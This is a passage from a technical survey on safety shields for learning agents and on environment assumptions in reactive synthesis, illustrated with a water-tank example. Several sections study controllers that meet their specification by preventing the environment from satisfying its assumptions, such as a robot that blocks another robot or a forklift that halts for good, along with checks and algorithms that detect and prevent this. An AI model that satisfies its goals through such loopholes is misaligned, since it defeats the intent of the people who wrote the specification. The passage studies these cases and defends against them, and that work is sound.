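| Drone, smaller grid | Timid | 1.4% | 55.4% |
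| Drone, smaller grid | Random | 96.2% | 72.2% |
| Drone, larger grid | Greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% |
| Drone, larger grid | Timid | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Drone, larger grid | Random | about 100% | 76.2% |

The share of actions the shield allowed ranges from 2% to almost 99%, and it does not correspond to the agent's risk of causing a violation. The timid drones had nearly the same risk in both grids, yet the shield allowed almost all of their actions in one and little more than half in the other. On the smaller grid, it allowed a far larger share of the random drone's actions than of the greedy drone's, although the random drone was four times as likely to cause a violation. One possible reason is that an agent with a fixed plan can keep proposing the same blocked move, so a single obstacle causes many interventions.

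Whether these figures show overcaution depends on the safety rule. If the rule forbids any risk, every block is justified, because each blocked action has a real chance of leading to a violation. If the rule allows a small probability of failure, many of the blocks are unnecessary, and probabilistic shields address this case. The comparison covers safety and allowed actions but not return, so it does not show how much the blocks reduced it.

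Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured return in a task where the shield's worst-case assumption about the adversary was false. An agent has to cross a grid without being caught by an adversary that patrols a fixed route, but the shield's model ignores the route and lets the adversary move in whatever way is worst for the agent. Across five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably, and its reward stayed low.

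Pranger and Könighofer take this to show the benefit of computing shields for the worst case. But a shield computed for the actual patrol route would also have prevented captures, and might have allowed shorter paths to the goal. The experiment therefore supports using a shield but doesn't show whether the worst-case assumption helped or hurt. Moderate overcaution would also be hard to detect from the rewards, because each step subtracts 0.01 and getting caught subtracts 1, so avoiding one capture offsets a hundred extra steps.

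### Has anyone varied only the assumption?

A clean test would train the same learner on the same task under two shields that differ only in what they assume the environment may do, then compare the returns in the same real environment. The start of this section compares the D = 1 and D = 2 shields this way on paper, for a tank simple enough to solve by hand, but none of the learning experiments described above makes such a comparison.

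*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a probabilistic shield built from the true model with one that estimates the model during training. In an aircraft task, the agent earned a slightly higher return with the estimated shield because it behaved slightly more riskily. But the agent also has to adapt to that shield as it changes with improving estimates, so the difference in return does not come from caution alone.

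The closest test with game-based shields is in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, which varies how late the shield receives its observations. A longer delay gives the opponent more options, because the shield has to allow for everything that may have happened since the last observation. In one scenario, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the shield has to consider positions up to 3 metres from where the car last detected the pedestrian.

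The researchers made the standard autonomous driver in the driving simulator CARLA more reckless. This driver did not learn, so differences in training could not affect the result. In the pedestrian scenario, longer delays made the shield brake earlier. In a second scenario, two cars approached a crossing. Without delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it started earlier and intervened over a longer period. It also switched on and off several times, because the worst case it had prepared for often did not happen.

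These results show that, with the same driver, a shield intervenes more when its assumption about the environment is more pessimistic. The driving experiments recorded the car's speed and when it braked, but not how much later it arrived or how a learner would have adapted.

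## How are assumptions about the environment added to a specification?

The ten-litre tank with D = 3 has no shield because the model lets the household draw 3 litres at every step. An engineer who knows that the household never behaves like this can add an environment assumption, a stated restriction on what the environment may do. The result is an assume-guarantee specification, which has the form

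if A, then G

where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. In the tank example, G says that the level always stays from 1 to 9. The agent has to keep G provided that the environment keeps A.

### Two ways to put an assumption into the game

If A lists the moves the environment may make in each state, for example only draws of at most 2 litres, the modeller can delete every other move. As shown earlier, deleting environment moves never shrinks the winning region or the set of permitted actions.

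The modeller can also keep the environment moves that A forbids and send them all to one extra state, which counts as safe and which the play never leaves. The agent therefore has no further obligation once the environment breaks A. Alshiekh and colleagues do this in their shields and call the extra state a "paradise state".

The shields from both methods permit the same actions as long as A holds. The deletion procedure never removes the paradise state, so a move that leads there never rules out an action. An action therefore passes the test exactly when all its allowed moves lead into the current set, and deleting the forbidden moves produces the same test. The shields differ only after the environment violates A. The shield built by deleting moves has no entry for what it then observes, while the one with a paradise state permits every action from then on. A later section covers more useful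 responses.

### An assumption about the past

Many useful assumptions depend on what has already happened. For example, the household described earlier never draws more than 1 litre in the step after a 3-litre bath. Whether it may draw 2 litres now depends on the previous draw, which the water level does not record.

One extra bit is enough to record it. Let b = 1 if the last draw was 3 and b = 0 otherwise. A state is now a pair (s, b) of a level and a bit, which gives 18 safe states:

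| State | Possible draws | Opening leads to | Closing leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, 0) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (s+2, 0), (s+1, 0), (s, 0), (s−1, 1) | (s, 0), (s−1, 0), (s−2, 0), (s−3, 1) |
| (s, 1) | 0, 1 | (s+2, 0), (s+1, 0) | (s, 0), (s−1, 0) |

The first pass of the deletion procedure removes only (1, 0). In that state, the household can empty the tank by drawing 3 if the inlet is open or 1 if it is closed. The state (1, 1) is kept because the next draw is at most 1, so opening the inlet raises the level to at least 2. At levels 8 and 9, closing the inlet is safe whatever the household draws.

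The second pass deletes nothing. Apart from (1, 0) itself, the only states that can lead to (1, 0) are at levels 1 to 3, and they do so only if the agent closes the inlet. It can open the inlet instead. So 17 of the 18 states are winning, and the exception is level 1 when the last draw was not 3. The shield permits these actions:

| Last draw | Winning levels | Opening permitted at | Closing permitted at |
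|---|---|---|---|
| Not 3 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 7 | 4 to 9 |
| 3 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 9 |

The shield now permits 26 of the 36 state-action pairs, up from none without the assumption. The bit also affects which actions it permits. At level 3, the agent may close the inlet only right after a bath.

In exchange, the guarantee now depends on the household's habits. If the level is 2 and two people take baths one after the other, the tank runs dry even with the inlet open.

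The same technique works for other assumptions about the past. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows that extra variables can track any condition on past events written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a system behaves over time. The history so far determines their values, so these variables give neither player new choices. But each extra bit can double the number of states.

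### Why plain implication does not work

"If A, then G" looks like an ordinary logical implication, which is true of a run if A fails at some point or G holds throughout. This reading causes problems even when A and G are both safety properties.

Suppose A is the assumption that no draw exceeds 2 litres, and the tank runs dry at step 5 after only small draws. G has failed, but the run can still satisfy "if A, then G", because A would fail too if the household drew 3 litres at step 1,000. A large draw could always come later, so no finite run proves a violation. The implication is therefore not a safety property, and the deletion procedure does not apply to it.

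The repair is to require G for as long as A has held:

at every step n, if A has held up to and including step n, then G has held up to and including step n

The repaired form is violated at the first step where G fails and A has not yet been violated, so it is a safety property. The game with a paradise state enforces exactly this property.

The repaired form implies the plain one, since it also requires G to hold forever if A does. The converse fails when the agent can count on A failing later. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues give an example with two counters. The environment must increase its counter at every step but cannot go above 10, and the agent must increase its own but cannot go above 5. Under the plain reading, the agent wins because the environment will eventually break its rule. Under the repaired reading, the agent loses because it breaks its rule first. Swapping the two limits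 makes the agent win under both readings.

In a Caltech thesis, Filippidis (2019) uses the name "stepwise implication" and studies how the timing should work when two components serve as each other's environment. If each component must meet its guarantee in a step only when the other does so in the same step, both can fail together without either violating its specification. Filippidis shows that this circular dependence disappears only if each component acts before seeing the other's current move and its requirement in each step depends only on what the other did in earlier steps.

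### Assumptions about what happens eventually

The assumptions so far are safety properties. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, so no finite run can violate it. An example is the assumption that the household infinitely often draws nothing.

It does not help the tank with D = 3. In general, let G be a safety guarantee, and let A be an assumption that the environment can still fulfil after any finite play, whatever the agent does. Then the agent can enforce "if A, then G" only from the ordinary winning region W, the set of states from which it can enforce G without assuming A.

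This holds because, if the game starts outside W, the environment can force a violation of G within a finite number of steps. After the violation, it switches to a strategy that fulfils A. The whole run satisfies A and violates G, so the agent loses.

In the tank example, the household can force a violation within seven steps by drawing water, and then draw nothing from then on. This satisfies the assumption that it draws nothing in infinitely many steps, so all nine levels are still losing.

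Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety assumption, which can help. For example, the assumption might be that the household draws nothing at least once in any three consecutive steps. The model then has to track the number of consecutive steps with a draw (0, 1 or 2), which gives 27 states. Repeating the deletion procedure leaves 24 of them winning. The exceptions are levels 1 and 2 with a count of 0, and level 1 with a count of 1.

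The length of the deadline determines whether the winning region is empty. With one dry step in every three, the household can draw at most 6 litres in three steps, and an open inlet supplies 6. With one in every four, the household can repeatedly draw 3, 3, 3 and 0 litres. This totals 9 litres every four steps, but the inlet supplies at most 8, so the winning region is empty again.

### Specifications with goals: GR(1)

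Eventual assumptions become useful when the guarantee also requires something to happen eventually. Suppose the agent in the tank example with D = 2 must keep the level between 1 and 9 inclusive and also bring it to 7 or more infinitely often. If the household draws 2 litres at every step, the level never rises, so an agent that starts at 5 cannot reach 7. If we assume that the household draws at most 1 litre infinitely often, the agent can meet the guarantee by opening the inlet at 7 or below and closing it at 8 or above. While the level is below 7, the inlet is open, so no draw lowers the level and it rises whenever the household draws at most 1 litre. The level therefore reaches 7 or more infinitely often.

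GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a class of specifications for such cases. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues expanded an earlier paper of the same title by Piterman, Pnueli and Sa’ar (2005). In the notation of temporal logic, GF p means that p is true infinitely often. The central part of a GR(1) specification is

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

with the assumptions on the left and the goals on the right. Each side can also have an initial condition and safety rules.

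Restricting specifications to the GR(1) form keeps the computation manageable. For arbitrary linear temporal logic formulas, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in formula length. Solving a GR(1) game with N states, m assumptions and n goals takes on the order of mnN² operations, each of which computes the states from which a player can force the next state into a given set.

Write ○S for the states from which the agent can force the next state into S. The winning region of an ordinary safety game is then the largest set Z with Z = F ∩ ○Z. For a GR(1) game with one assumption p and one goal q, the winning region is

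νZ. μY. νX. (q ∧ ○Z) ∨ ○Y ∨ (¬p ∧ ○X)

where ν stands for the largest set that satisfies the equation and μ for the smallest. The three parts of the formula describe what can make a state winning:

- q ∧ ○Z: the goal holds now, and the agent can continue to another winning state.
- ○Y: the agent can get closer to the goal. Because Y is the smallest such set, it can do this only finitely many times before making good on one of the other two parts.
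- ¬p ∧ ○X: p is false now, and the agent can keep the play in such states forever unless it gets an opportunity to move towards the goal.

In GR(1) games, safety follows the repaired implication. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically generated robot controllers, explains that the agent must therefore keep its safety rules for as long as the environment has kept its initial condition and safety rules, even if the environment later breaks a liveness assumption. Liveness assumptions thus cannot excuse a safety violation, whether or not the environment can fulfil them.

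*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, 2025) uses GR(1) specifications for shields so that a learner stays safe and can still reach its goals. This is harder than enforcing safety alone. In the D = 2 tank, an agent can close the inlet at level 5 any finite number of times without harm, but if it does so every time, the level may never reach 7. A shield that lists the permitted actions for each state cannot allow every finite delay and also forbid an endless one, so there is no single maximally permissive shield of the kind that safety games provide.

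### How an agent can win by breaking the assumption

The third part of the formula holds whenever p stays false, whether the agent or the environment keeps it false. The agent can therefore win without reaching its goal if it can stop the environment from fulfilling the assumption.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players is injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring one of them.

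Their technical example is a system that answers requests. The specification assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before the system has granted it. It requires the system to grant each request in the next step. If the system never grants anything, the environment cannot make another request after the first, so it cannot make infinitely many. The assumption then fails, and under plain implication the system has met its specification by doing nothing.

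The repaired implication blocks this strategy because "grant in the next step" is a safety rule, and the system breaks it one step after the first request, when the environment has broken none. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, the strategy works again, because refusing forever never breaks a safety rule and still prevents the environment from making infinitely many requests.

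*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a real controller that sometimes stopped its forklift permanently. The specification assumed that the station sensor keeps its value while the forklift stands still, and that the forklift eventually leaves a station after driving forward. If the forklift drove forward and was still at the station one step later, the controller stopped it for good. Under the first assumption, the sensor reading could then never change, so the environment could not fulfil the second assumption, and the controller no longer had to meet its goals.

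A shield that enforces only safety can have the same problem if its safety assumptions conflict. Suppose the specification for the D = 3 tank assumes that the household draws at least 1 litre at every step, and also that it draws nothing while the inlet is closed. When the agent closes the inlet, no draw satisfies both assumptions. In the games of Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, the agent wins if the environment has no legal move left. So all nine levels count as winning, and the shield permits closing the inlet at every level, including level 1. The real household would break one of the two assumptions, and could empty the tank by doing so.

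A maximally permissive shield permits every winning strategy, including those that win only by exploiting the conflict, so it is particularly exposed to this problem. A learner rewarded for keeping the level low might well find such a strategy. The safety games described at the start require every action to have at least one possible outcome, so a modeller who deletes forbidden moves should check that each action still has one.

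### Testing the assumption

One safeguard is to allow only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) imposes this condition, which rules out assuming, for example, that the agent's output eventually becomes true. The environment can't ensure that, since it controls only the inputs. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats an assumption as a set of strategies the environment might use and requires the set to be non-empty. If it were empty, every agent strategy would achieve every goal, because there would be no environment strategy that could make it fail.

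The request example fails this test, and so do the two conflicting rules for the tank. However, even if an assumption passes, the agent may still be able to exploit it later in the game. For example, an assumption might say that if the household ever switches on its boiler, the inlet will open infinitely often afterwards. The household can keep this assumption by leaving the boiler off. But if it switches the boiler on, which the rules allow, the agent can break the assumption by keeping the inlet closed forever.

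Klein and Pnueli proposed a stricter condition, well-separation, under which the agent can never force the environment to violate its assumptions. To check for it, Conner and colleagues describe a game that keeps the assumptions, drops the agent's initial condition and safety rules, and replaces the agent's goals with an impossible one. The agent can win this game only by making the assumptions fail. If it can do so from at least one state that the environment can legally reach, the specification is not well-separated.

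In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications and found that many allowed the system to force the environment to violate its assumptions. Their method also finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes this problem. The tools for *Spectra* (2019), a specification language, highlight this set in the engineer's editor and can compute a strategy that shows how the system can make the assumptions fail.

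The check finds the problem but leaves the engineer to rewrite the specification, and Conner and colleagues show how awkward that can be. Their robots carry out actions that may fail, such as grinding beans in a coffee-making task. If every attempt can fail, no controller can guarantee coffee, so a designer wants to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. A natural way to write this is

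GF (the robot grinds → grinding succeeds in the next step)

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so this assumption holds automatically if the robot does something else infinitely often, such as logging each failure before trying again. The environment can then make every attempt fail without violating the assumption, so the assumption is too weak to be useful.

A stronger version of the assumption adds a variable that marks a grinding task as outstanding from when the robot starts grinding until it succeeds. The assumption says that, infinitely often, either no grinding task is outstanding or one succeeds. Logging a failure no longer satisfies the assumption. But after one failed attempt, the robot can stop grinding permanently. The task then stays outstanding forever, which violates the assumption, so the robot no longer has to make coffee.

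They also tested a version that changes the guarantee instead. It requires that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or an action fails to complete. The robot cannot avoid this requirement by breaking an assumption, but it also satisfies the specification if its actions keep failing forever. In six comparisons across four domains, only this version, without the extra variable, produced working controllers under both encodings they tried. Their software only warns about a lack of well-separation, but it blocks a controller if a separate check finds other defects, such as a loop from which the robot can never reach its goal.

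### Computing strategies that leave the assumption intact

Some reasonable assumptions fail the well-separation test because the environment needs the agent's cooperation to satisfy them. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) uses the example of a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so robots can move between the rows only through the two middle cells. One robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that a second robot in the maze visits the other two corners infinitely often.

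Without that assumption, the second robot could park in the middle and the first could never get past. The assumption lets the first robot wait for the passage to clear. But the first robot can block the second just as easily, so the specification is not well-separated. Solving the game with slugs, a standard GR(1) tool, produced a strategy that blocked the second robot. Once the second robot had moved to the upper row, the first went to the lower left corner and stayed there. If the second robot did not set off immediately, the first parked in the middle. In both cases the first robot abandoned its own task, but the strategy was still formally correct.

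They leave the assumption unchanged and restrict the agent's strategy. A strategy is non-conflicting if, after every finite play that follows it, the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. Parking in the lower left corner fails this condition because the second robot needs that cell. Their algorithm finds a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to pass, crosses, and then waits again on the way back.

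No change to the GR(1) formula could achieve this. Such a formula is evaluated on one run at a time, but the condition also depends on moves that the environment could have made but did not. The same endless loop can be acceptable in a game where the environment could have left it at every turn, and unacceptable in one where it never could. The algorithm therefore adds a fourth level of nesting to the three in the formula above, but its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

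*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) has a similar aim. It describes how to compute controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when the specification would allow it, and gives quick tests for detecting specifications that allow this.

A non-conflicting strategy always leaves the environment able to satisfy its assumptions, but does not guarantee that it will. If the second robot breaks down in the middle of the maze, the first waits forever. Some specifications have no non-conflicting strategy because they can be realized only by preventing the environment from satisfying its assumptions. An ordinary GR(1) tool still returns a controller for these specifications, whereas the algorithm of Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck reports that no suitable strategy exists.

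## Can a missing assumption be computed?

The ten-litre tank with D = 3 became winnable when an engineer who knew the household added the rule that a draw of 3 litres is followed by a draw of at most 1. Without that knowledge, the engineer has only an empty winning region. An algorithm can work backwards from it to find restrictions on the household that would let the agent win, but it cannot determine which of them the household obeys.

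### Forbidding only the fatal moves

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann describe such an algorithm in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*. It first finds the set C of positions from which the two players could keep the system safe forever if they cooperated. These include positions in which the agent has acted and the environment has yet to respond. The deletion procedure finds C if its test is relaxed to delete a position only when every move from it leads outside the current set. The assumption then forbids each environment move from a position in C to a position outside C.

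Under this assumption, the agent can win from any position in C. It always has a move that stays in C, because the procedure deleted any position without one, and the assumption forbids the environment from leaving C. The environment can always satisfy the assumption, whatever the agent does, because each environment position in C also has a move that stays in C.

No smaller set of forbidden moves works from every position in C. If the environment may still make one of these moves, it can do so when the game starts at the position where that move is available. The move takes the game outside C, where a violation is certain even if both players cooperate. The smallest set is therefore unique, and computing it takes polynomial time in the size of the game. The assumption also excludes no safe run, because any run that contains a forbidden move ends in a violation.

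In the tank with D = 3, every position belongs to C. Whatever the level and whatever the agent has just done, some draw keeps the level from 1 to 9. The household has 72 possible moves, four draws for each of the 18 level-action pairs, and the algorithm forbids ten of them:

| Agent's action | Level before the action | Forbidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Close | 2 | 2 and 3 |
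| Close | 3 | 3 |
| Open | 1 | 3 |
| Open | 8 | 0 |
| Open | 9 | 0 and 1 |

The shield now permits all 18 pairs and leaves the household to prevent the failure. If the agent opens the inlet at level 9, the household has to draw at least 2 litres to stop the tank overflowing. If the agent closes it at level 1, the household has to draw no water. A run obeys the assumption A exactly when the level stays within 1 to 9, which is also the guarantee G for this tank, so "If A, then G" is true whatever the agent does.

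If the agent acts sensibly, far fewer household moves need to be forbidden. Forbidding only a draw of 3 at level 1 with the inlet open makes all nine levels winning. The agent can then open the inlet at levels 1 to 7 and close it at levels 4 to 9, which is 13 of the 18 pairs. The uniqueness result still holds because this single ban does not work from every position in C. If the agent has already opened the inlet at level 9, the household can still make the tank overflow by drawing nothing.

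The one-move assumption forbids less than the ten-move one but is hardly more plausible, since people don't check the tank's level before running a bath. Both assumptions make the household's draws depend on the level because the level determines whether a draw is fatal. Real draws depend on factors such as the time of day and what people have just used water for. An assumption can therefore be as weak as possible and still not describe how any real household uses water.

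### Why there may be no weakest assumption

Besides counting forbidden moves, we can compare assumptions by the runs they allow, calling A weaker than B if A allows every run that B allows and some others. Chatterjee and colleagues show that under this ordering there may be no single weakest sufficient assumption. In their example, the agent must either keep its output on until a first signal arrives or keep it off until a second signal arrives. Assuming that the first signal eventually arrives is enough, and so is assuming that the second one does. Assuming only that at least one of them arrives is not enough, because the agent has to set its output before it knows which one will.

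Weakening an assumption in this sense can also shift the restriction onto the agent. Suppose the agent must respond one step after every input and may never respond twice in a row. Two consecutive inputs make this impossible, so the natural assumption is that they never occur. A weaker assumption rules out consecutive inputs only in runs where the agent never responds without having received an input. After such a response, consecutive inputs may occur, so the agent must avoid responding without an input, although the original specification allowed it.

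They conclude that the weakest assumptions under this ordering allow only a single implementation. Such assumptions would suit someone who wants one controller, but not someone building a shield, which is meant to leave the learner a choice of actions.

### Fair moves

The same algorithm adds a second kind of assumption for specifications with goals. It selects some of the environment's moves and requires them to be fair, meaning that if a position with a selected move comes up infinitely often, the environment must make that move infinitely often.

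The tank with D = 2 must stay safe and reach level 7 or more infinitely often. Starting from level 5, two fair moves are enough: a draw of 1 at level 5 with the inlet open, and the same draw at level 6. The household can then no longer keep the level at 5 or 6 forever by always drawing 2.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this by translating a standard problem, whether a logical formula can be made true, into a game. The result holds even for a single goal that has to recur.

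Their algorithm therefore finds a set of fair moves from which no single move can be dropped. It starts with every environment move in the set, then removes moves one at a time as long as the agent can still win. To test a set, it treats the fair moves as random, since a random choice repeated forever takes each option infinitely often with probability 1. Each test takes quadratic time when there is a single recurring goal. The final set depends on the order of removal, so a smaller one may exist.

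### Learning from counterstrategies

A counterstrategy is an environment strategy that defeats every strategy of the agent. It shows how the environment wins, so it also suggests what to forbid. Li, Dworkin and Seshia used this idea in 2011, and Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed it into the following search:

1. Compute a counterstrategy for the current specification.
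2. Find simple formulas that are true of every run in which the environment follows it.
3. Negate each formula. Each negation is a candidate assumption that rules out this counterstrategy. Discard candidates that contradict the existing specification.
4. Add each candidate in turn and check whether the agent can now win. If not, compute a new counterstrategy and go back to step 2, up to a chosen depth.

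The two methods differ in where the formulas come from. According to Alur and colleagues, users of Li, Dworkin and Seshia's method supply templates, which are formulas with blanks, and the method tries every way of filling them in. Alur and colleagues' method derives the formulas from the graph of the counterstrategy, and the user only chooses which variables may appear. It looks for three kinds of formula: p eventually holds, p eventually holds forever, and p is at some point followed immediately by q. Their negations are that p never holds, that p is false infinitely often, and that q never directly follows p.

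Without any assumption, the household can defeat the agent in the D = 3 tank by drawing 3 litres at every step. If the draw is the only variable allowed in the formulas, this counterstrategy yields three candidates. One of them leads to a second round:

| Counterstrategy | Candidate assumption | Can the agent win? |
|---|---|---|
| Always draw 3 | Never draws 3 | Yes |
| | Infinitely often draws something other than 3 | No, the tank can run dry first |
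| | Never draws 3 twice in a row | No, alternating 3 and 2 drains the tank |
| Alternate 3 and 2, after adding "never 3 twice in a row" | Never draws 2 right after 3 | Yes |
| | Never draws 3 right after 2 | Yes |
| | Never draws 2 | Yes |
| | Never draws 3 | Yes |
| | Infinitely often draws at most 1 | No, the tank can run dry first |

Alternating draws of 3 and 2 litres remove 5 litres every two steps, but an open inlet supplies only 4. Forbidding a draw of 2 after a draw of 3, in addition to forbidding a second 3, gives the previous section's rule that at most 1 litre may be drawn after a draw of 3.

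A search that stops at its first success would never get that far, because it would return "never draws 3", which turns the model back into the tank with D = 2. An engineer who knows that the household takes baths would have to reject this answer and continue the search.

The second round also produces a rule that people might not have thought of, which is that a bath (a 3-litre draw) never comes right after a draw of 2 or 3 litres. Adding a bit that records whether the last draw was at least 2 litres gives 18 states, and 17 of them are winning, the same number as under the original rule. But a household that fills a bath and then uses 2 litres to wash the dishes breaks the original rule and obeys the new one. The search gives no basis for choosing between them.

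The agent from the earlier bath example, which opens the inlet at 5 or below and closes it at 6 or above, stays safe under both rules, so the choice between them does not matter for that fixed strategy. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) compares strategies by the set of input sequences on which each one wins. For this agent, the set contains every sequence that obeys either rule and many that break both, such as two draws of 3 followed by small ones. But a shield cannot use the whole set as its assumption, because a learner that takes other permitted actions may fail on some of those sequences.

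### How well the search works

Alur and colleagues tested their method on two specifications. The first describes a lift that serves three floors and may move up only if somebody has pressed a button. The agent could satisfy this specification until they also required the lift to visit every floor infinitely often, because the environment can then win by never pressing a button. After one counterstrategy and three candidates, the search had found two assumptions that work: that somebody presses a button infinitely often, and that somebody presses one after every step without a press. Alur and colleagues consider the first more reasonable.

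A designer might instead decide that the guarantees are wrong and let the lift move up without a request. The search cannot produce this fix because it only adds assumptions.

The second test comes closer to having a known right answer. It started with a working specification for AMBA AHB, a protocol for sharing a connection between parts of a chip, and removed the assumption that the connection is ready infinitely often. The search recovered this assumption from a counterstrategy with five states, after generating five candidates. It also found other assumptions that let the agent meet its guarantees, but one of them implies that a particular component never requests the connection after the first step, which leaves that component practically unused.

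The method is sound, since any assumption it returns lets the agent win. It is not complete, because a suitable assumption may lie beyond the chosen depth or require variables the user left out.

### Weaker and shorter assumptions

*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) removed the need for the user to choose variables. The method takes a single run of the counterstrategy and writes two logical formulas. The first describes the run and the assumptions, and the second describes the guarantees. Because the run breaks a guarantee, the two formulas contradict each other, so there is always a third formula, called an interpolant, that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both. The interpolant explains the failure, and negating it gives candidate assumptions.

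Suppose a run of the tank ends with a draw of 3 at level 1. One possible interpolant is that the level is 1 and the household draws 3. Its negation, that the household never draws 3 at level 1, lets the agent win from all nine levels. This assumption is also weaker than "the household never draws 3". Cavezza and Alrajeh report that their assumptions were weaker than those of earlier methods. But in this example, the assumption is weaker only because it includes the level, which also makes it implausible. The method can use an interpolant only if its formula splits into separate conditions on individual states.

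A search that keeps adding assumptions without removing any can also accumulate redundant ones. In the second round of the tank search, adding "never draws 3" makes the earlier assumption "never draws 3 twice in a row" redundant. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, remove redundant assumptions during the search. They record which counterstrategies each assumption eliminates, and delete an assumption if the others still eliminate every counterstrategy found so far.

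In one example protocol, the environment can request a resource and clear it. The agent must issue a valid grant infinitely often, but it may not mark data as valid during a clear or issue a grant right after one. The environment wins by clearing at every step. The interpolation method first adds the assumption that the environment infinitely often refrains from clearing. This is not enough, because the environment can still time its clears to prevent a valid grant. The method then adds a second assumption, that no clear follows a step in which the data is not valid. The second assumption would have been enough by itself, but a search that only adds assumptions never tries it alone.

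In their experiments, removing redundant assumptions consistently led to shorter solutions and let the search examine more candidates. It can also leave fewer solutions to find in the time available, so they propose a hybrid version to compensate. The result is minimal only with respect to the counterstrategies seen so far, so it need not be the weakest possible assumption. For example, "never draws 3" is minimal after the first round.

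### Larger specifications

The tank's counterstrategies can be described in a few words, but Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017) note in *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications* that counterstrategies for realistic specifications often contain thousands of states. They compute a condensed version that groups states and labels each group with conditions that explain how the environment forces a violation. On 14 specifications for Lego robots and on other benchmarks, this version was usually much smaller than the full counterstrategy and took orders of magnitude less time to compute.

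*Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two algorithms that use the condensed version to generate assumptions. Both are symbolic, meaning that they handle large sets of states as formulas instead of listing the states one by one. The first can suggest many repairs but may find none for some specifications that have one. The second is complete, so it always finds a repair if one exists, but it offers only one. An engineer who can recognise a realistic assumption on sight may find several suggestions more useful than completeness.

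Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, return to the approach of forbidding moves in the game. They ask for three properties:

- Sufficient: the agent can win from every position where it could win with the environment's cooperation.
- Implementable: the environment can fulfil the assumption whatever the agent does.
- Permissive: every run that meets the agent's specification also satisfies the assumption.

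For safety games, they arrive at the same assumption as the 2008 algorithm, so they would forbid the same ten draws for the tank. No other list of forbidden moves passes for this tank, because leaving out any of the ten makes the assumption insufficient and adding any other move excludes a safe run.

Their main advance concerns recurring goals, for which the fair moves described above can exclude successful runs. In the D = 2 tank, suppose the agent opens the inlet at level 5 and the household draws nothing, so the level rises to 7. The agent then closes the inlet, the household draws 2, and the level returns to 5. If this repeats forever, the tank meets its goal, but the household never makes the required fair move of drawing 1 litre at level 5. Anand and colleagues instead use groups of moves and require the environment to make at least one move from each group infinitely often. A group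 containing draws of 0 and 1 at level 5 allows this run, since the household keeps drawing 0 there.

They give up on finding the smallest assumption, and in return they can avoid the NP-hard problem. Their algorithm takes time proportional to at most the fourth power of the number of positions, even for a general class of goals. They compared their tool, SImPA, with the earlier tool GIST on 230 games from a synthesis competition, with a limit of one hour per game:

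| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, including timeouts | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Average time, excluding timeouts | 64.8 s | 209.2 s |
| Timeouts | 0 | 59 |
| Games with no assumption generated | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster than GIST on every game. The original GIST was no longer available, so Anand and colleagues wrote their own version for the comparison, with a changed stopping rule that they say makes it faster. GIST fails on some games regardless of speed, because forbidden moves and single fair moves cannot express a sufficient assumption for every game.

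### Readable assumptions

An engineer has to understand an assumption before judging whether it is realistic. Alur and colleagues criticise the 2008 algorithm for producing an assumption that is hard to understand. Its result is an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that may have no equivalent in temporal logic.

Chatterjee and colleagues encountered the difficulty in a simplified hardware specification, where the system must eventually grant every request but may not issue a grant right after a cancellation or another grant. The environment wins by cancelling at every step. Assuming that it never cancels solves the problem, but the resulting system could ignore the cancel signal. Their algorithm computed a better assumption, which allows cancellations, but they could not express it as a temporal logic formula and presented it as a diagram instead.

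Short formulas are easier to judge but can still mislead. For the protocol with clears, Alur and colleagues found a pair of rules, one forbidding a clear from following a step with a request and the other forbidding a clear from following a step without one. Each rule looks like a modest restriction, but together they forbid the environment from ever clearing after the first step.

Restricting the formulas to a few variables makes them shorter and easier to read, but it can also make the assumption stronger, because the formulas can no longer include the circumstances in which a move is harmless. For example, "never draws 3" is easier to understand than "never draws 3 at level 1 with the inlet open", but it forbids draws of 3 in all 18 level-action pairs instead of one.

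### Who can check that the assumption is true?

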